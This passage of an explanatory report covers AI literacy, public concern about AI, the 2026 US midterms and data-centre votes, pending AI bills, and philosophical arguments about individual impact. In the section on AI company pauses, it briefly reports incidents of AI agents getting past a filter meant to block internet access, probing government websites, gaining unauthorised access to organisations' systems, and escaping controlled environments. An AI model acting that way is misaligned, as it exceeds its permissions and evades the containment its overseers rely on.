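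The 48% figure may overstate the warning's effect. The warning reduced the shift in opinion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 8.4 without a warning, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. The two figures differ because the AI's influence varied a lot between topics, and the two ways of averaging give those topics different weights. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions straight after the chat, when some people may have been reluctant to admit that an AI they had just been warned about had swayed them. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

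Even a two-point reduction is worthwhile when the warning is only a few sentences long. But participants read it immediately before the chat, and a school lesson years earlier might not work as well. A campaign that uses chatbots to win votes has no reason to display the warning, so a platform or a law would have to require it. The warning could also make people resist a chatbot that is telling them the truth, for example about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they leave open how a warning would affect beneficial persuasion.

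### Dependence and loss of skill

Unlike fraud and persuasion, dependence on AI can develop without anyone intending harm. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at maths with ChatGPT but 17% worse in exams than students who hadn't used it. The junior programmers who learned with an assistant also had lower quiz scores.

Teaching people about AI might reduce their dependence on it a little, since the undergraduates who knew least about it were the most willing to let it write their assignments. But that is only a correlation, and a student who knows that practice builds skill may still skip it when tired. Another approach is to change the assistant.

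*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 704 people. One group worked without AI, another used an ordinary AI assistant, and the others used AI with feedback that made them reflect on their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both. The feedback led people to hand less of their thinking to the assistant.

It didn't do so by improving their self-knowledge. On a final test marked out of six, every group scored higher than it had predicted, by between half a point and a point on average. The error was 0.60 points with the feedback and 0.53 with ordinary AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a product can change how people use AI without making them better judges of themselves. People were overconfident on the law school problems, so whether AI users overrate or underrate themselves seems to depend on the task.

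We can't infer much about emotional dependence from any of this. A lonely user of a companion app may know that it is software and still return to it every evening, so the app's design probably affects dependence more than any lesson about AI does.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, made AI literacy a legal duty for companies that provide AI systems or use them in their work. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others operating the systems for them had sufficient AI literacy. Companies had to consider what those people already knew and whom the systems would be used on.

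The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relieve companies of this duty and have governments encourage training instead. Legislators kept the duty but softened it, in a package of amendments that also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates the package's publication to 24 July 2026. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the outcome, but it offers AI courses and so has an interest in the duty.

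The change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier duty required only a best effort and didn't guarantee a result. But "support" is easier to satisfy than "ensure", so a company may now be able to claim that it has complied by sending everyone a short video, which the phishing trials suggest might achieve little.

No published evaluation seems to show whether Article 4 has reduced errors, fraud or dependence. A company with many branches could test the effect on errors cheaply by training staff at half of them first and comparing how many AI mistakes reach customers in each half. The duty covers only people who work with AI systems on a company's behalf, so it leaves out a pensioner who answers a scam call, a voter arguing with a chatbot or a schoolchild using AI for homework.

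### Where training is enough

Training works best when people often encounter the same kind of mistake, soon learn when they have made it, and face nobody who is trying to outwit them. An accountant who uses AI for spreadsheets meets all three conditions, because she sees dozens of answers a week, she can check whether the totals match, and the software doesn't adapt its errors to her checks. Fraud meets none of them, since a person may face one serious attempt in several years, from someone who has studied what victims look out for.

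| Harm | What understanding adds | What helps when understanding fails |
|---|---|---|
| False answers in familiar work | Probably a lot, if checking is quick | Links to sources; a second reader |
| Fake faces and voices | Some, until the generators change | Calling back; bank checks on unusual payments |
| Phishing at work | Very little | Mail filters; security keys |
| Political persuasion | Some, if the warning comes with the chat | Rules that make campaigns disclose their chatbots' purpose |
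| Loss of skill | Unclear | Assistants that make users think first; exams without AI |
| Emotional dependence | Probably little | Age checks; limits on features that prolong use |

Researchers have tested some of the safeguards in the last column better than others, and rules on chatbots' purposes would be hard to enforce against a foreign government. But unlike teaching, most of them also protect people who never took the course. AI literacy is still useful to the people who choose the safeguards. A hospital manager who knows that training barely reduces phishing, for example, can spend the money on security keys instead.

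## Does public concern change laws and company conduct?

A hospital can buy mail filters and security keys on its own, but many other safeguards against AI need a law or a decision by a frontier developer. Wiblin believes public concern can bring about such laws and decisions, because politicians who expect to lose votes over AI will act on the issue. Warnings make people more concerned, and more Americans now call AI a priority. It is harder to show whether that concern changes what legislators and companies do, since accidents, lobbying and party politics affect them at the same time.

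### What a call to a legislator does

The best evidence that contacting a legislator works comes from Michigan. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly divided the state's legislators into two groups, and a campaign urged constituents to contact only one group about a particular bill. According to an abstract of the working paper printed by Washington Monthly, the campaign raised that group's support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Bergan's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015) adds that the effect didn't depend on a legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

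That is a large effect. If 50 members of a 100-seat chamber would have supported a bill anyway, a campaign with the same effect across the whole chamber would raise the total to about 62. But Bergan and Cole tested one bill in one state. A member of Congress hears from far more people, and AI companies can pay for a campaign on the other side. Bergan also points out that researchers know less about campaigns to influence legislators than about campaigns to win elections.

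*Contacting your legislator?*, in the Hoptown Chronicle, describes research on coalitions working to get people to contact lawmakers about major bills in New Hampshire and Michigan. The results are therefore a better guide to joining an organised campaign than to writing a letter on impulse.

Surveys of congressional staff are even more encouraging but weaker evidence. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, more than nine in ten staff said a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member. They rated personal emails nearly as highly and form letters much lower. But many members aren't undecided, and staff have an obvious reason to say their office listens to voters. They may also be wrong about what changed a member's mind. The Michigan experiment avoids these problems because it compared actual votes.

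Calling a legislator can have an effect partly because legislators often don't know what their constituents want. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staff frequently misjudged opinion in their own districts or states, and that those with more contact with business groups misjudged it more. Dozens of polls have already established that voters are worried about AI, so a caller may add little by saying so, but few of those polls ask about a particular bill.

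The campaign group 5 Calls provides phone scripts for people who want to contact Congress. Callers using its script *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* choose one to three of six requests, which range from banning superintelligence to limiting the water that data centres use. An office that receives fifty of these calls learns that people are anxious about AI, but it may hear dozens of combinations of requests. If callers all named the same bill, the campaign would be closer to what Bergan and Cole tested.

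### Whether policy follows majority opinion

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of wealthy Americans and organised interest groups. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time. About eight in ten voters want AI developed carefully, but campaigners shouldn't expect a law just because the majority is large.

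Critics think Gilens and Page were too pessimistic. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found in the same data that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%. When two groups agree this often, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government listened to. Ordinary voters do get much of what they want, though perhaps only because richer people want it too.

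Neither side's figures show what will happen with AI, where organised business groups have been spending heavily to prevent strict rules. Wiblin's emphasis on salience has better support. In a 2003 review of research on opinion and policy, Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion affects policy more when people care more about the issue.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent national issue. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*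 describes the combined 56% as referring to AI and data centres together. If so, the figure may combine voters angry about noise from a nearby data centre with voters afraid of human extinction.

AI and data centres looked much less important in answers to other poll questions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1% of voters named them as the most important issue. In a Gallup poll, they ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. These results are compatible, because voters could name several major factors but only one top issue.

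In Ohio, 55% of voters polled called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, as did 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Leading Democrats in Ohio and Texas had focused their campaigns on data centres. The similar figure in Mississippi suggests that the concern is national, though it could also mean that voters readily call an issue important when a pollster mentions it.

An exit poll also can't show how many people would have voted differently without the issue. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If 2.5% of voters switched from Husted to Brown over data centres, the issue decided the race. That is fewer than one in twenty of the Ohio voters who called it a crucial or major factor. But if all of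 those voters would have voted the same way anyway, the issue didn't affect the result.

Campaigns behaved as if the issue mattered. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about the tech industry's conduct, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies. Its search terms included "surveillance" and "kids online", so not all of the advertisements were about AI. Most linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and fewer warned about AI's dangers.

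### Money on both sides

Much of the industry's money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

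The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, as a state legislator. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for the industry and is poor evidence that supporting AI rules loses votes. It is also poor evidence that industry money can't beat a candidate, since Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him.

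Using federal records, Sledge (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the two networks' spending on the Bores race in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. He finds that they spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics of the AI industry told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI.

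Late in the campaign, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) mentions that national conditions were strongly against Republicans, and each network had also backed primary candidates who won seats in November. Super PACs that want allies in the next Congress prefer safe seats, so their success rate is weak evidence of what their money achieved. The networks' reluctance to mention AI is more revealing, because it suggests their own strategists didn't think the subject would win votes.

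### Local votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say in local ballots. Counts of the measures range from 41 to 47, partly because some results came in late. In every count, Harwood in North Dakota, with fewer than a thousand residents, was the only community to side with data centres. Its voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

Elsewhere voters approved outright bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and requirements for public consent. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters backed a ban on new data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and in the village of Perry 87% approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With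 Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project.

These votes changed the law, which polls and protests can't do by themselves. They also affected the industry. In WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*, a representative of the Data Center Coalition admits to doubts about Ohio's appeal and says that companies must earn trust before building. Another industry group announced a voluntary pledge to be open about projects and avoid straining local power and water supplies.

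However, projects in Ohio that already have permits or are under construction will mostly go ahead. Companies can also build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

Some politicians changed course before anyone voted. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen checked the records and found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic system. Public pressure led to the promise, but the state kept it only after an outside group checked. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only".

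### Electricity, the national swing and Ohio

Many people were complaining about their electricity bills, so all this shouldn't be read as a vote against dangerous AI. *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast, describes the same anger a year earlier, when Democrats ousted two Republicans from Georgia's utility commission. Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years, and the typical household was paying $175 a month. Demand from data centres contributed to rising bills, as did the cost of modernising the grid.

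In a national survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, the researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and only 10% utility costs. Electricity may have mattered more in Ohio, where WVXU's environment reporter found people worrying about what they would have to give up next. Only a minority in the national survey mentioned distrust of AI, and presumably even fewer mentioned extinction.

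The national swing towards Democrats is a strong alternative explanation for the candidates' results. Democrats won a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024, so they would probably have done well in Ohio whatever Brown said about data centres. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and background. Opposition to data centres could have affected how people planned to vote, but people who already disliked the Republicans' record may have come to dislike an industry that Trump praised.

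The swing explains much less about the ballot measures. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. A separate question on the ballot let them oppose a data centre without voting against their party.

Ohio accounts for 21 of the successful measures, which makes the national picture less impressive than it looks. The group Conserve Ohio helped write ten of them, so they weren't all independent efforts. Outside Ohio, Fox 2 Detroit's figures leave 23 successful measures and one failure, so voters elsewhere were just as hostile when asked. But towns usually hold these votes because residents already object, so the towns that voted aren't typical. Researchers could learn more by comparing how far votes for Congress shifted in places near a proposed data centre and in similar places without one.

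Conserve Ohio's campaign is evidence that organisation matters as well as opinion. The group wants the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and its organiser estimates that volunteers have gathered about 150,000 signatures since April. The number required depends on turnout in the last race for governor, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). November's high turnout raised it from 413,387 to more than 459,000, so the group has about a third of the signatures it needs.

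### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed the ban in May, and Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep a version of it. The most visible opponents of the ban were officials and lawmakers. Forty state attorneys general objected, followed by 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. All of them had their own authority to defend, besides any concern about AI, so the vote doesn't prove that the public can beat the technology industry, as campaigners sometimes claim.

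Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first negotiated a weaker, five-year ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to delete the ban. Blackburn wanted states to keep protecting children and musicians until Congress passed its own rules. Child-safety groups and some of Trump's populist supporters had also campaigned against the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, even Cruz voted to delete it, so the margin overstates the strength of senators' opposition.

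Voters may still have had an indirect influence, because governors and attorneys general are elected and protecting children from technology companies is popular. But the vote mainly shows how much easier it is to block a proposal when powerful people in both parties already have reasons to oppose it. Passing a new law requires many of the same people to agree on what should replace the status quo.

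The defeat also didn't last long. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and considered withholding money from states with laws he thought too burdensome. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on some state laws, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

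State legislators can try to pass laws in the meantime, but they don't always succeed. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia wrote a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. Voters evidently didn't punish him for the bill, but it is unclear how many had heard of it.

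### Why AI companies slowed down

OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The July attack on Hugging Face is the most likely cause. Coxon's post can't have caused the pause, because OpenAI announced it three weeks before he posted. The EU's AI Office also sent its first requests for information after the announcement. But OpenAI knew that European regulators could now fine it, and it had already disclosed its part in the attack, so fear of penalties or bad publicity could have contributed.

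A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Stopping the affected run looks like a direct response to an accident, but the wider pause came within hours of a public disclosure, when OpenAI also had its reputation to consider.

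Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders' office nevertheless complained in September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to slow down. That is too harsh, because these measures delayed real work, but the companies decide when the pauses begin and end.

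Staff probably had more influence on what the companies said in public. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation and the messages of support from other Anthropic employees. He asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals need rivals or governments to agree, so they face the collective action problem that puts a company at a disadvantage if it slows down alone.

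The timing suggests that Coxon influenced when Amodei wrote, though perhaps not what he thought. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, and the summer's incidents had given him new reasons. Employees have an advantage over customers because they are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company. Some have also appealed directly to Congress. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly supported Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

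The midterms came after all of these decisions and so can't have caused them, though companies could see the polls and prepare for a less friendly Congress. Incidents therefore explain the pauses best, while employees and public attention help explain why company leaders began openly calling for a slower pace. Internal emails or minutes from August and September would be much better evidence than the order of events, but companies seldom publish them.

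Incidents and new capabilities also affect governments. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about how quickly someone could use it to exploit security flaws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes reports from early May 2026 that the White House was considering requiring government clearance before some models were released. In June, Trump signed an order that only invited developers to share models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The same article says that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up AI bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

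Six weeks before the election, Trump himself moved the other way, telling the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Large majorities wanted caution, but he evidently didn't expect disagreeing with them to hurt him much.

### Bills before Congress

By September, Congress had several AI bills but little prospect of passing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed proposals by Kennedy, Sanders and Josh Hawley that had no timetable for a vote. Kennedy thought passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible", and he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that it would probably also be impossible in the weeks afterward.

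Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have an emergency off switch controlled by the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would waste time, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

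*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk dates the bill to 3 September, but the Los Angeles Times and Common Dreams say it launched on 23 September. The later date fits better, because Common Dreams reports that Trump gave his UN speech the day before. The bill therefore followed both Coxon's post and Amodei's essay, though Sanders' office gave the summer's incidents as the reason for the bill.

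The FRONTIER Act had a better chance of passing because it came from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among those who introduced it on 23 July. It applies only to the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including independent audits and timely reports of safety incidents. As first written, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas.

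After the election, Trahan changed that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. According to Politico, as cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues, she also wants audits of AI systems that help to build new models, and may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. This is the clearest sign so far that the election result affected an AI bill, but it doesn't establish that voters' concern about AI was responsible. Trahan, a Democrat, has less need of a Republican partner with a Democratic majority, whatever voters think about AI.

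| Bill | Main effect | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, risk plans and incident reports for the largest developers | Trahan is rewriting it; full new text not yet public |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban, and a pause until federal rules exist | Long odds in the outgoing Congress |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An off switch for advanced models | Paul blocked the attempt to pass it quickly |
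| Eleven bills from a House package | Research, cybersecurity, education and other matters | Through committee in July; none had reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Chip export bills | Tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | Supporters want to add them to the annual defence bill |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Obernolte hoped to combine the eleven bills for a vote in December. The chip rules may become law first, since the House leaders of both parties support adding some of them to the defence bill. The rules gained momentum largely because of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and anger over how the government had policed sales to China. They could slow Chinese AI development, but they do not cover how American companies test their own models.

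Any of these bills that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they haven't agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they would lose control over part of the subject.

The industry is also preparing for the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA's argument that replacing state AI laws with one national standard would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. CCIA's own economist produced that figure, using the group's assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

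Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three leaders. To get a strict law past a veto, its supporters would have to make AI matter to Republican voters as well. Many of those voters already oppose data centres but don't choose candidates on that basis.

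## How large is one person's effect?

A strict AI law needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, and tens of millions of voters choose the members. Someone deciding whether to spend an evening writing a letter may suspect that it won't change the result. Philosophers have debated whether such acts make a difference for decades, mostly using examples from pollution, meat and elections. The expected effect of an act is the chance that it changes an outcome, multiplied by the size of the change. Philosophers disagree about how small the chance is, and about whether a person still has a reason to act when it is practically zero.

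### A Sunday drive, a pint of water and a crate of chickens

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines a man who drives his gas-guzzling car just for fun. Climate change will be as bad if he stays at home. Sinnott-Armstrong went through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concluded that none of them obliges an individual to cut emissions. He allowed that staying at home might be morally better, but thought that governments have to fix the problem and that individuals should press them to do it.

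Pressing a government may be just as futile as private restraint. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky points out that many signatures on a petition can change a government's decision, but that it is hard to believe any one signature does.

Derek Parfit thought that tiny effects count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a crowd of wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and an equally large crowd of people who each have a pint of water. They pour the water into a cart and send it to the men, who share it equally. If there are 1,000 people in each crowd, one pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice. But together the men drink the whole pint, so it would be strange to say that the person who gave it did nothing for them.

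Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that this works for pain. He adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which a victim is wired to a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch makes a difference the victim can feel, so flipping one doesn't seem to increase the victim's pain, yet all of them together cause agony.

Kagan answers that some switch must make a difference. Hedden defends a similar claim in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. If turning on each additional switch left the victim exactly as well off as before, he would be exactly as well off with 1,000 switches on as with none. He plainly isn't, so at least one switch must affect how well off he is. Hedden allows an exception for cases where one outcome is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another.

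Other cases have an obvious trigger. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore one chicken suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken sold.

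More generally, suppose n people act, one of them triggers a harm B, and they gain a total benefit g. Each person's expected result is g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the group does more harm than good. If Kagan is right, people can judge a single act by the average effect of all such acts.

### Systems that absorb small changes

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects using the average effect of purchases to estimate the effect of one. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. The 18,001st sale would therefore trigger a larger print run, but a customer who knows all this also knows that her purchase has almost no chance of being that sale, so the average effect is irrelevant to her decision.

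Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. A supermarket can sell unsold meat for dog food, and a rancher can respond to bad prices by feeding his cattle less instead of raising fewer. If one household turns off its lights, a power station can't detect the change.

Hedden replies that buffers move the triggers further apart without removing them. A shopper is then less likely to reach one, but reaching it may cause a larger change. Shoppers also seldom know as much about the meat trade as Richard's customer knows about Richard. Even if a rancher ignores a small fall in profits this year, that fall could affect what he or his rivals invest in later.

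A buffer can also absorb the effect of a whole group. If 1,000 extra customers arrived in a month when Richard would have sold 15,000 shirts, he would sell 16,000 and still print 20,000. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes this point against Budolfson. When a buffer makes one person's act pointless, it often gives the whole group the same reason not to act, so the individual's reasons and the group's don't conflict. A group has a reason to act that its members seem to lack only if it is large enough to exceed the buffer.

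Budolfson is right that nobody can assume a 1/n chance of making a difference without checking how the system works. But his T-shirt example depends on the customer knowing where the trigger is and how many other people will buy. A customer who knows neither has a much better chance of making a difference.

### The chance of tipping a result

If at least N people must act, one more person changes the result only when exactly N − 1 others act. If success is worth V, then:

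Expected effect = (chance that exactly N − 1 others act) × V

In the earlier example of a town with 10,000 residents, every letter to the authorities did a little good. Suppose instead that the authorities act only if at least 5,000 residents write, and that acting reduces the expected harm by $5 million. A resident's letter then matters only if exactly 4,999 of the other 9,999 write. The table shows how the value of her letter depends on how many others she expects to write. "Give or take 500" means a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 500, so the number who write is within 500 of the middle value about two-thirds of the time.

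| How many others she expects to write | Chance that her letter decides | Expected value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 9,999, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | $500 |
| About 5,000, give or take 500 | 1 in 1,250 | About $4,000 |
| About 4,000, give or take 500 | 1 in 9,200 | About $540 |
| About 3,000, give or take 500 | 1 in 3.7 million | About $1.35 |

For the bell-shaped cases, the chance is roughly (0.4/s) × e^(−d²/2), where s is the standard deviation and d is the number of standard deviations between the expected turnout and the number needed. Because d is squared, the chance falls very quickly as the gap grows. A letter is well worth an evening that she values at $50 if she expects 4,000 others to write, but not if she expects 3,000.

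When all turnouts within a range are about equally likely and the range includes the number needed, the chance is one divided by the width of the range. The chance is therefore close to 1/N when the range is about as wide as N, as it might be for a new campaign that nobody knows how to predict. It can be several times larger than 1/N in a contest that everyone expects to be close. It is far smaller when turnout is predictable and well away from the number needed, as with Richard's T-shirts.

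A person can have a larger effect by recruiting others. If an organiser expects 3,000 letters and persuades another 1,000 people to write, the chance of reaching 5,000 rises from about 0.003% to 2.3%. That increase is worth about $114,000 to the town, or $114 per recruit, compared with $1.35 for a letter from one person acting alone. So a group can have good reason to act together even when no member has much reason to act alone.

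### What a vote is worth

In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan applied this reasoning to elections. Like a letter in the town example, a vote makes sense mainly for someone who counts other people's gains as well as her own. In an electorate of n voters, the chance of deciding a reasonably close election is roughly k/n, where k depends on how close it is. If the better candidate would benefit each person by b and the population is P, the expected benefit of a vote is (k/n) × P × b. A country with ten times as many voters also has about ten times as many people to benefit, so the expected benefit doesn't shrink as the country grows.

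In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls taken a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary to win by the chance that the state would be tied if it were necessary. The result was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

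If we assume the better president would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, the total is $33 billion. A vote would then be worth $3,300 in one of those four states and $550 on average. But a voter may be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, her vote is worth a fifth as much.

Brian (2008), in *Go Vote!*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objected that the argument makes some heroic assumptions and doesn't explain why people in every state should vote. The estimated chance of a tie depends heavily on how a forecaster treats uncertainty. If a million voters each independently have a 51% chance of choosing one candidate, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. If the forecaster allows that the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 46% to 56%, the chance is about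 1 in 100,000. Real forecasts are uncertain, so the second model is more realistic for a competitive state, but the chance is negligible where one party reliably wins by 30 points.

### Helping without being decisive

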